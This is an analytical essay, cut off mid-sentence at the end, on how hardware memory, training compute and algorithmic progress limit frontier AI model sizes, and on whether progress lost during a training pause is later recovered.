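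The memory also has to hold the stored text of every request in progress. If half the memory goes to parameters, the largest model that fits is

parameters = total memory × 0.5 / bytes per parameter

An 8-bit parameter takes one byte. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory, and half of that can hold 320 billion parameters. A rack of 72 chips with 288 GB each has 20.7 TB, and half of that can hold about 10 trillion. Storing parameters in 4 bits doubles both parameter counts.

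| Scale-up domain | Chips | Memory per chip | Total memory | 8-bit parameters in half the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 0.32 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 6.9 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 10 trillion |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 10 trillion |
| Google TPU 8i domain | 1,152 | 288 GB | 332 TB | 166 trillion |

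The memory sizes are well documented. Nvidia's product page lists 288 GB per chip and 20.7 TB per rack for Vera Rubin, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) gives the sizes for the GB200 and GB300. Google Cloud lists 288 GB for the TPU 8i, a chip for running models, and StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives the size of its domain. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives 576 chips, or eight racks, as the maximum for a single linked Nvidia system, but the standard product has 72.

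Sources disagree on the speeds. Nvidia's product page gives the Vera Rubin chip a memory speed of 19.2 TB per second, but Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 22. For the links within the rack, the product page gives 216 TB per second and an Nvidia datasheet gives 260. The roadmap that Wccftech reported gave a much lower memory speed, 13 TB per second, and scheduled the system for the second half of 2026. Google Cloud promised its new chips to customers "soon" but gave no date.

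### How reading speed limits the number of racks

Let T be the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. A Vera Rubin chip takes 288 GB / 19.2 TB per second, or 15 milliseconds. Suppose parameters fill half the memory of each rack and the developer divides the model among n racks. A request has to wait while each rack reads its parameters, which takes n × T/2. The racks also have to read the stored text, but each rack reads it only for the requests it is working on at that moment, so this adds only about T/2 over the whole chain. One pass through the model takes

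(n + 1) × T / 2

Turning this into a limit requires choosing a speed, so suppose users want 80 tokens per second. Developers can speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together. If each pass yields three tokens, it can take up to 37.5 milliseconds, so for T = 15, n can be at most 4. Four Vera Rubin racks have 83 TB of memory, and half of that holds 83 trillion 4-bit parameters.

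Reading speed can matter as much as capacity. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so reading all of it takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24. At 80 tokens per second, a developer can chain two GB200 racks but can use only one GB300 rack, so the newer system has a lower limit, about 20 trillion 4-bit parameters instead of 27 trillion. The limits also depend on the speed users will accept. At 40 tokens per second, a developer could chain nine Vera Rubin racks, with room for more than twice as many parameters. The formula ignores delays from the network and the arithmetic, so real systems would be somewhat slower.

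### A projection of model sizes to 2031

In 2026, an independent analyst combined the training and running limits into a projection for each year from 2023 to 2031. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the electrical power a leading developer can devote to one pretraining run, and convert it into chips.
2. Multiply by the chips' 8-bit speed, assuming three months of training at 40% of peak.
3. Calculate the best number of active parameters, with 120 training tokens for each when one parameter in eight is active, or 240 when one in thirty is.
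4. Compare the total parameters with what a chain of Nvidia's systems can run at 80 tokens per second.

For the 2026 model, the analyst assumed 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100s. Three months of training on those chips would provide about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a model with √(1.3 × 10^27 / (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.3 trillion active parameters, or roughly 10 trillion in total.

| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most that Nvidia systems can run (4-bit) |
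|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.17 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
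| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | no estimate |

In 2024, the ideal model would have been at least three times too large for the available servers. From 2025, racks have enough memory for models with one in eight parameters active, and from 2028 they have enough for models with one in thirty active. The analyst expects training compute to be the tighter limit from 2028 on. Total model size grows eightfold between 2027 and 2028, while compute only about triples, because models become sparser and text is in short supply.

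The analyst assumed that developers have 200 trillion different tokens to train on. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion, 4.5 times as many. The analyst divided this shortfall equally by assuming that the developer uses the text 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be. By 2031, the same rule makes the model about four times larger than it would otherwise be.

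This rule has weak support. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) finds that developers who have to repeat text should at first increase parameters and training tokens in the usual proportion, and after many repetitions should favour more tokens over more parameters. Applying that finding here would mean no extra parameters, so the 2028 model would have about 110 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion, and the 2031 model at most about 370 trillion instead of 1,400 trillion.

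Many of the other inputs are also guesses. No developer has published how much power it devotes to a pretraining run, so the analyst inferred 1 gigawatt for 2027 and 3 for 2028 from reports about companies' total capacity. The analyst chose the 80 tokens per second, the share of memory for parameters and the threefold gain from guessing ahead. The figures from 2029 onward also depend on an Nvidia generation called Feynman, whose speed and power use the analyst estimated from manufacturing plans.

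Nvidia's figures match the projection's speed per chip but not its number of chips per gigawatt. A later copy of Nvidia's product page describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Vera Rubin chips and 700 × 10^18 FLOP per second of 8-bit training speed. That works out to 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, exactly what the projection assumes, but also to 400,000 chips per gigawatt, compared with the analyst's 290,000. With Nvidia's chip count, the 2029 run would have nearly 40% more compute. The best model would be only about 17% larger, because size grows with the square root of compute.

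### The wait between a launch and large numbers

New racks don't change what a developer can offer until it has enough of them to serve its customers. Nvidia launched the GB200 rack in 2024, but the analyst dates the first gigawatt-scale sites with such racks to 2026. Factories, electricians and builders have limited capacity, so deliveries of one type of system are spread over many months and sometimes two years. The projection assumes that a system is common about a year after its release. A developer can still use the first deliveries to train a large model with RL while it waits for enough racks to release that model widely.

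Late in 2025, the same analyst forecast on this basis that OpenAI would have too few Nvidia racks to offer a model with several trillion parameters to all its users until mid to late 2026. The analyst also forecast that Google and Anthropic, using Google's chips, might have models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026. Outsiders can't check these sizes because the developers don't publish them. The analyst had also expected OpenAI to release a version of GPT-4.5 with much more RL soon, but noted in 2026 that this had not happened even though racks had become available.

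The advantage of Google's chips looks larger than the analyst expected in 2025. The forecasts put the smallest linked group of Google's Ironwood chips at 50 TB of memory, and the TPU 8i domain has more than six times that. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes a network designed for reasoning models that fully connects 36 groups of chips into one pod. The table's right-hand column covers only Nvidia systems, so a developer with enough TPU 8i pods could run larger models than that column shows for 2026 and 2027.

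### Objections to the projection

Some critics doubt that a scale-up domain is a real limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designed the system for running its V3 model around units of 320 chips in 40 servers, with the experts spread across the servers and connected by the ordinary network. The analyst replied that network delays would be too long for a much larger model, because each token crosses the network about twice per layer. Neither side had measurements from a model with tens of trillions of parameters. DeepSeek's design does show that the limit depends partly on software.

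Farseer, a newer scaling law, has the best ratio of tokens to parameters rising with compute instead of staying fixed, which would make models smaller than projected and increase the need for text. But Farseer is based on runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so applying it to the next model requires extrapolating nearly as far as using the fixed ratio does. A developer that spends most of its compute on RL might also prefer smaller models, because RL requires the model to generate a lot of text, and each token takes less compute with fewer active parameters. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of the best model size for training that is mostly RL.

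One commenter mentioned reports that Kyber, Nvidia's next rack design, would be late. The projection for 2028 is based on Kyber racks that hold 110 TB each. If developers had only Vera Rubin racks that year, the limit would stay near 83 trillion parameters, about a third of the projected 240 trillion. Of all the inputs, the date of a new rack design probably affects the size of released models most directly.

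The projection is more credible through 2027 than for later years, because most of the hardware exists and the models would need little repeated text. The training compute is still uncertain. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The projection assumes a run of that size for the models of 2026, so if he was right, models are about a year behind the table.

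### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5

Developers don't always build the largest model they can. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a pretraining run that used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. It released GPT-5 six months later, and Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

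GPT-4.5 was hard to train and expensive to run. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for those of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and 10 times as much for output tokens. Lockwood infers from the 15-fold price that each copy of the model occupied about 15 eight-chip servers, or 120 chips (*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, 2026). He assumes that GPT-4o fitted on one server and that OpenAI earned the same margin on both models.

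If half the memory is used for 8-bit parameters, 120 chips with 80 GB each could hold 4.8 trillion parameters. An estimate based on the tenfold price for output, which depends more on memory, would be 80 chips and 3.2 trillion parameters. The analyst behind the projection guessed 7 or 8 trillion. These figures are speculative, but even the lowest is ten times what one eight-chip server could hold under the same assumptions. OpenAI had trained a model that early 2025 hardware could run only slowly and at great expense, and shut it down in July.

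At the same time, OpenAI had developed new RL methods that taught models to reason before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the older methods. Developing the new methods required many experiments, which take longer on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic's coding models, so it applied the methods to a smaller model that it could finish sooner. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5.

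Chips were also in short supply. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the beginning of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would tie up around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them for its customers and experiments.

Lockwood goes further and concludes that developers no longer need giant training clusters and are finishing the current ones mostly because they have already spent the money. He has first-hand experience of the difficulties from working on training systems at Microsoft while GPT-4.5 was in development, but he now works for VAST, a storage company. His evidence for shorter runs comes from about two dozen production training runs by developers he doesn't identify.

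Evidence also suggests that GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected from its compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow compared Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models came out within eight months, so their methods differed little. tmychow then extended the relation between their compute and benchmark scores to GPT-4.5, which scored at or slightly above the prediction. On this evidence, larger pretraining runs still worked in 2025, but RL gave more improvement for the money.

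That advantage was bound to shrink. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing their compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and any further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

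### What cancelling a model changes

The calculations depend on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how much memory each domain of linked chips has. Cancelling a finished model changes none of these. Under the projection, a developer that withheld a 10-trillion-parameter model in 2026 could still train a 30-trillion-parameter model for 2027, because it would train that model from scratch on new chips, most of which it would have ordered long before. Similarly, OpenAI's shutdown of GPT-4.5 did not delay the arrival of larger racks.

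Stopping a training run has a small, calculable effect on the size of the best model. In the earlier example, a two-week stop with a fixed finishing date reduced the available compute by 14%, which makes the best model about 7% smaller.

Cancelling a release could still affect the next model indirectly. The developer might earn less and order fewer chips, which would reduce its capacity a year or more later. It would also learn less about running a large model for many users. Its engineers would still learn from the training run about the failures to expect at the next scale, whether or not the company releases the model. How quickly a developer can make up for a longer stop depends on its hardware and on what its researchers do in the meantime.

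## What statistical studies say about compute and better methods

When a developer stops training a model, its researchers can keep looking for better methods. The value of that research depends on how much past progress came from methods and how much from compute. Researchers have tried to separate the two statistically, and their estimates of the yearly gain from methods range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

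### Effective compute

Suppose a model reaches a certain score with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and a year later a different model reaches the same score with 3 × 10^24. Methods have become three times as efficient, which is what researchers mean by algorithmic progress. If a developer also uses five times as much compute, it gets a result that would have taken 15 times as much with the old methods. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute:

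growth in effective compute = 5 × 3 = 15

Because the factors multiply, their shares again come from logarithms:

share from compute = ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59

share from methods = ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41

Recorded training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the oldest estimate below is that methods improved threefold a year. If methods improved sixfold a year, their share of progress would be 53%.

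Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers use data from many models to fit a formula in which performance depends on both compute and release date. They treat the effect of release date, with compute held constant, as a measure of better methods. But compute has also increased over time, and nobody trained a giant model with the methods of 2012, so the data contain few cases that researchers could use to separate the two effects.

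### Two estimates of progress in methods

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, recording how well each predicted the text in a few standard collections. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss but let every parameter and every token count for more each year:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(a × years))^α + B / (D × e^(b × years))^β

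N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make each of them more effective. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how accurately each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

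One study estimated that better methods from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, or about threefold a year. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it made up 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. The study also averaged each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, which attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to compute.

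No pair of models in the data shows a saving near 22,000-fold, so the figure comes from extrapolating the yearly rate. A later correction by Parker Whitfill of MIT, which accounts for the correlation between compute and date, would cut the 22,000-fold figure by about a factor of ten and the yearly rate to about 2.4. The original study covers only pretraining, and it counts better training text as a better method.

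Ho worked on a newer estimate that includes reasoning models and other late training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical method behind the ECI to score 179 models on a single scale, from their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k separately, they turned to families of models that a developer trains with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

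e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on those twelve models. The yearly saving is fivefold with k from the original Llama family and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1- to 50-fold. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, they found a ninefold yearly saving, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

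The central estimates fit the record of training compute fairly well. With k at 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The total is 0.57, compared with measured growth of 0.55 at the frontier. By these estimates, methods and compute contributed about equally. If compute had stopped growing but research had continued undisturbed, capability would have risen at a little over half its actual rate.

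Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain credited to better methods may come from better training data. It also says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The distinction between methods and data matters during a training pause, because a developer can collect and clean data while its training chips do something else.

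### Catching up with an old result

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of about a dozen score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the author tracked the smallest training compute with which any model had yet reached that level, then fitted a line to these records to estimate how fast the compute needed falls. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented levels was nearly 60-fold. After taking other studies into account, the author judged the overall rate to be 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

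Estimates for individual levels ranged from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold one. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the Rosetta Stone study, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained the result. When the author removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. Even so, their forecasts for one recent DeepSeek model were similar. Shah expected the compute needed to match its score to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author expected a 20-fold fall.

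Reasoning models cause a further problem because they save training compute partly by using more compute for every answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares two models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests and took about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the saving over a full year would be 40-fold. But the newer model wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

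Matching an old result is also easier than getting a new one. A developer that is catching up knows the result is possible and may know roughly how others got it. It can train a small model on a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. None of this helps the developer that has the best model in the world. For this reason, the Rosetta Stone study left out models known to be distilled, so its sixfold estimate is closer to the rate at the frontier. That rate is harder to define because it depends on how well old methods would have performed with more compute than anyone gave them.

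The table below compares the estimates. One is from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Study | What models had to match | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
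| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark capability, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | An old benchmark score, at the least compute | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

The range in the last row belongs to the author's overall judgement of 20-fold.

The frontier estimates are the relevant ones for a developer that pauses its own training, since they indicate what its researchers might gain with the chips it already has. The catch-up estimates matter more for its rivals. If a developer withholds a model, competitors can't train on the model's answers, so they would probably take longer to match it than the MIRI figures imply.

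Faster improvement in methods also shortens the longest worthwhile training run. In the earlier formula, raising the yearly gain from methods from threefold to sixfold reduces that length from 8.6 months to 5.7.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They built a small language model with current methods, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. Replacing all of them together, including the basic design of the network, increased the compute needed 7.9-fold, although multiplying the individual effects would give 21.7. With generous allowances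 from other studies for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total saving was about 76-fold, compared with the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

To look for the missing gains, they compared two network designs at different sizes. Before 2017, language models mostly used LSTMs, which read text one word after another. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew. If the loss falls in proportion to 1 / C^a with the old method and 1 / C^b with the new one, the saving is proportional to

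C^(1 − a/b)

If a were three quarters of b, for example, every 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the saving by ten.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues do, reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two gains that grow with scale account for 88% of it on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's inventions may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

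The logarithm of 20 is about 37% of the logarithm of 3,360, so nearly two thirds of the gain from methods appeared only because developers used them with far more compute. In the worked example with fivefold compute and threefold methods, moving that part of the gain from methods to compute raises compute's share from 59% to about 85%. The exact number isn't reliable, but if the experiments are right, a study that credits all improvement over time to methods gives compute too little credit.

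The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so using that as the baseline would show no yearly improvement.

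*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of this kind, in which better methods raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, further improvements in methods bring no gain until the developer has more chips. The paper calls the evidence against the simple split conclusive, which seems too strong. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and their main results are extrapolations over several powers of ten. When they varied the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25% in either direction, the gains that grow with scale still made up most of the total. But nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and the experiments leave out RL and all methods invented after 2023.

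Other estimates for the transformer are consistent with a large effect of scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the compute saving at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and notes that some methods that help large models do nothing for small ones or make them worse. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.2 times, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

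A training pause keeps compute at its present level. Existing methods already save a lot of compute at that level, but the pause postpones the extra savings they would bring in a larger run. Researchers may also overlook a new method that only helps at a larger scale, because it can look mediocre in a small test.

### Compute for experiments

Compute also matters because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to limit progress even if AI systems supplied plenty of research labor. They also thought AI systems could get much more out of the same chips by designing and choosing experiments better, and that overall progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

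Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily researchers' thinking can replace experiments that need compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a firm minimizing its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the firm can readily substitute between researchers and compute. When σ is near 0, it needs them in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without more compute.

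Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and firms had increased compute per employee by an even larger proportion.

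They then tried a different assumption. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the useful quantity is the number of large experiments a firm can afford:

number of large experiments ∝ research compute / training compute of the largest models

The best models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each large experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, but firms kept running them. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate can't be statistically distinguished from 0. A value of 0 would mean that researchers achieve nothing extra without more large experiments. Whitfill and Wu did not choose between the two versions.

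The data can't settle it either, because firms do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every firm and year, although the second version is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. They say the one-third figure could be badly wrong. It looks low beside Denain and Wu's figures, in which research compute is about nine times what the final runs use, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. Using a different constant would not change either estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

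The value of σ matters greatly for a developer that stops buying or using chips but keeps working on methods. If σ is above 1, the developer could run many copies of a model as researchers and improve its methods without more compute, as long as better methods make the number of copies it can run grow fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, those copies would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that substitution is probably easier in AI research than in the industries economists usually study because researchers can, for example, run smaller experiments and extrapolate. That works less well for methods whose benefit appears only at a large scale, so if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the lower estimate of σ becomes more plausible.

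Methods could improve faster for a while if a developer uses the chips freed by a cancelled release or a stopped training run for experiments. But a stop that covers experiments on the most capable models would end the large experiments.

### Reasoning models and the ECI

The best evidence that a new method can change the pace of progress comes from reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models that don't reason before answering gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves on four measures of progress. On three, including the ECI, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, with a jump when reasoning models appeared and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards.

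The 6 points a year can't be credited to scale and the other 8 to better methods, because reasoning models also use more compute, both for RL, which developers scaled up very quickly from a small base, and for each answer. Developers also moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so the slower trend may partly reflect neglect. Still, the difference shows that developers found a use for additional compute that brought larger gains than pretraining alone.

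The Rosetta Stone scores give a rough estimate of how much of the trend ordinary growth in training compute could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are about 0.7 to 0.8 units apart in that study and 20 points apart on the ECI scale. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.27 units a year, or about 6 to 8 ECI points. That is close to the whole annual gain of non-reasoning models and about half the annual gain at the frontier. The estimate depends on k, which is uncertain, and training compute for non-reasoning models may not have grown that fast in those years.

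The date of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it in April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. The first reasoning model came out five months later, so either something other than reasoning models contributed or the data are too sparse to fix the month. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133 to 138 for the score of o1-mini, where the faster series begins.

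Ho and colleagues also found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. In tests on artificial data, their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. A slowdown after a pause of a few weeks would be harder to establish, particularly if the developer publishes no scores for its newest models.

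### Task lengths under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked how AI agents' capability would change if compute grew more slowly for years. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

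Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on effective compute, the product of methods A and training compute C. Methods improve through experiments, with experimental compute E as the only input:

horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The constant β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and λ is the return to more experiments. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, and the horizon follows a power of effective compute, then

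growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is half the rate on a log scale, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. In this model, better methods don't make up for slower growth in compute, because progress in methods slows too.

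Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a log scale, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Adjusting for how each developer had divided compute between parameters and text raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

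The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which the press reported in September 2025. Growth in compute stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. If larger models gain less from each increase in compute, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models hint, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

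The projected slowdown depends mostly on the assumption that only compute limits research. This assumption rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips, a possibility on which Whitfill and Wu's estimates disagree. Including human researchers in the calculation changes little. If their numbers keep growing at the old rate of 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But a developer could add AI agents much faster than that.

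Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper cites evidence that the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four during 2024. Training compute did not start growing faster to match, so the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth may not be constant. Reasoning methods could have raised it, and another such discovery could raise it again. The spending projection also predates Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. That growth does not refute the forecast, which has the slowdown beginning only around 2028.

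METR expected a milder effect in its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected compute limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, and developers to partly compensate by investing more in methods. It also expected AI systems to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would bring a one-month horizon sooner.

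The forecast of a seven-year delay is therefore best read as what would happen if compute limited everything and growth slowed permanently. A stop of a few weeks is different because the theory describes rates that settle after months of slower growth, and it ignores the time between getting chips, finding better methods and finishing a model.

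## Whether lost time is made up after a pause: models and historical comparisons

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes the simplest models of what happens when a developer stops training larger models for six months and then starts again. In the model without catch-up, progress resumes at its old rate, so the developer stays six months behind its old path for good. In the model with catch-up, the developer uses the chips and methods that accumulated during the pause to jump to the level it would have reached anyway. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

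If growth only resumes after the pause, a leading developer that pauses alone gives up some or all of its lead. If capability jumps, the developer keeps its lead, but society has to absorb all the missed progress at once. Stein-Perlman considers a jump worse for safety than the same progress spread over the whole period. Researchers learn most from working with powerful models shortly before models become very dangerous, and governments and auditors can prepare more easily when progress is smooth.

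A jump happens only if developers can catch up and either the restriction ends suddenly or they find a way around it. A cap on training compute that is permanent or rises slowly would cause no jump. Stein-Perlman therefore advises governments to think about what follows a cap before they impose one. His concern also applies to voluntary pauses, because a developer can end its own pause at any time. Most of the pauses of 2026 were voluntary, so the main uncertainty is how much developers can catch up.

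### A six-month pause in numbers

At the fivefold yearly rate, training compute grows by √5 ≈ 2.24 in six months. Suppose a developer pauses for that long and its budget for the largest run doesn't change. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, the same money buys √1.49 ≈ 1.22 times as much compute at the end of the pause. The share of the missing growth that this supplies is

ln 1.22 / ln 2.24 ≈ 0.25

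If growth then continues at its old rate, the lasting delay is

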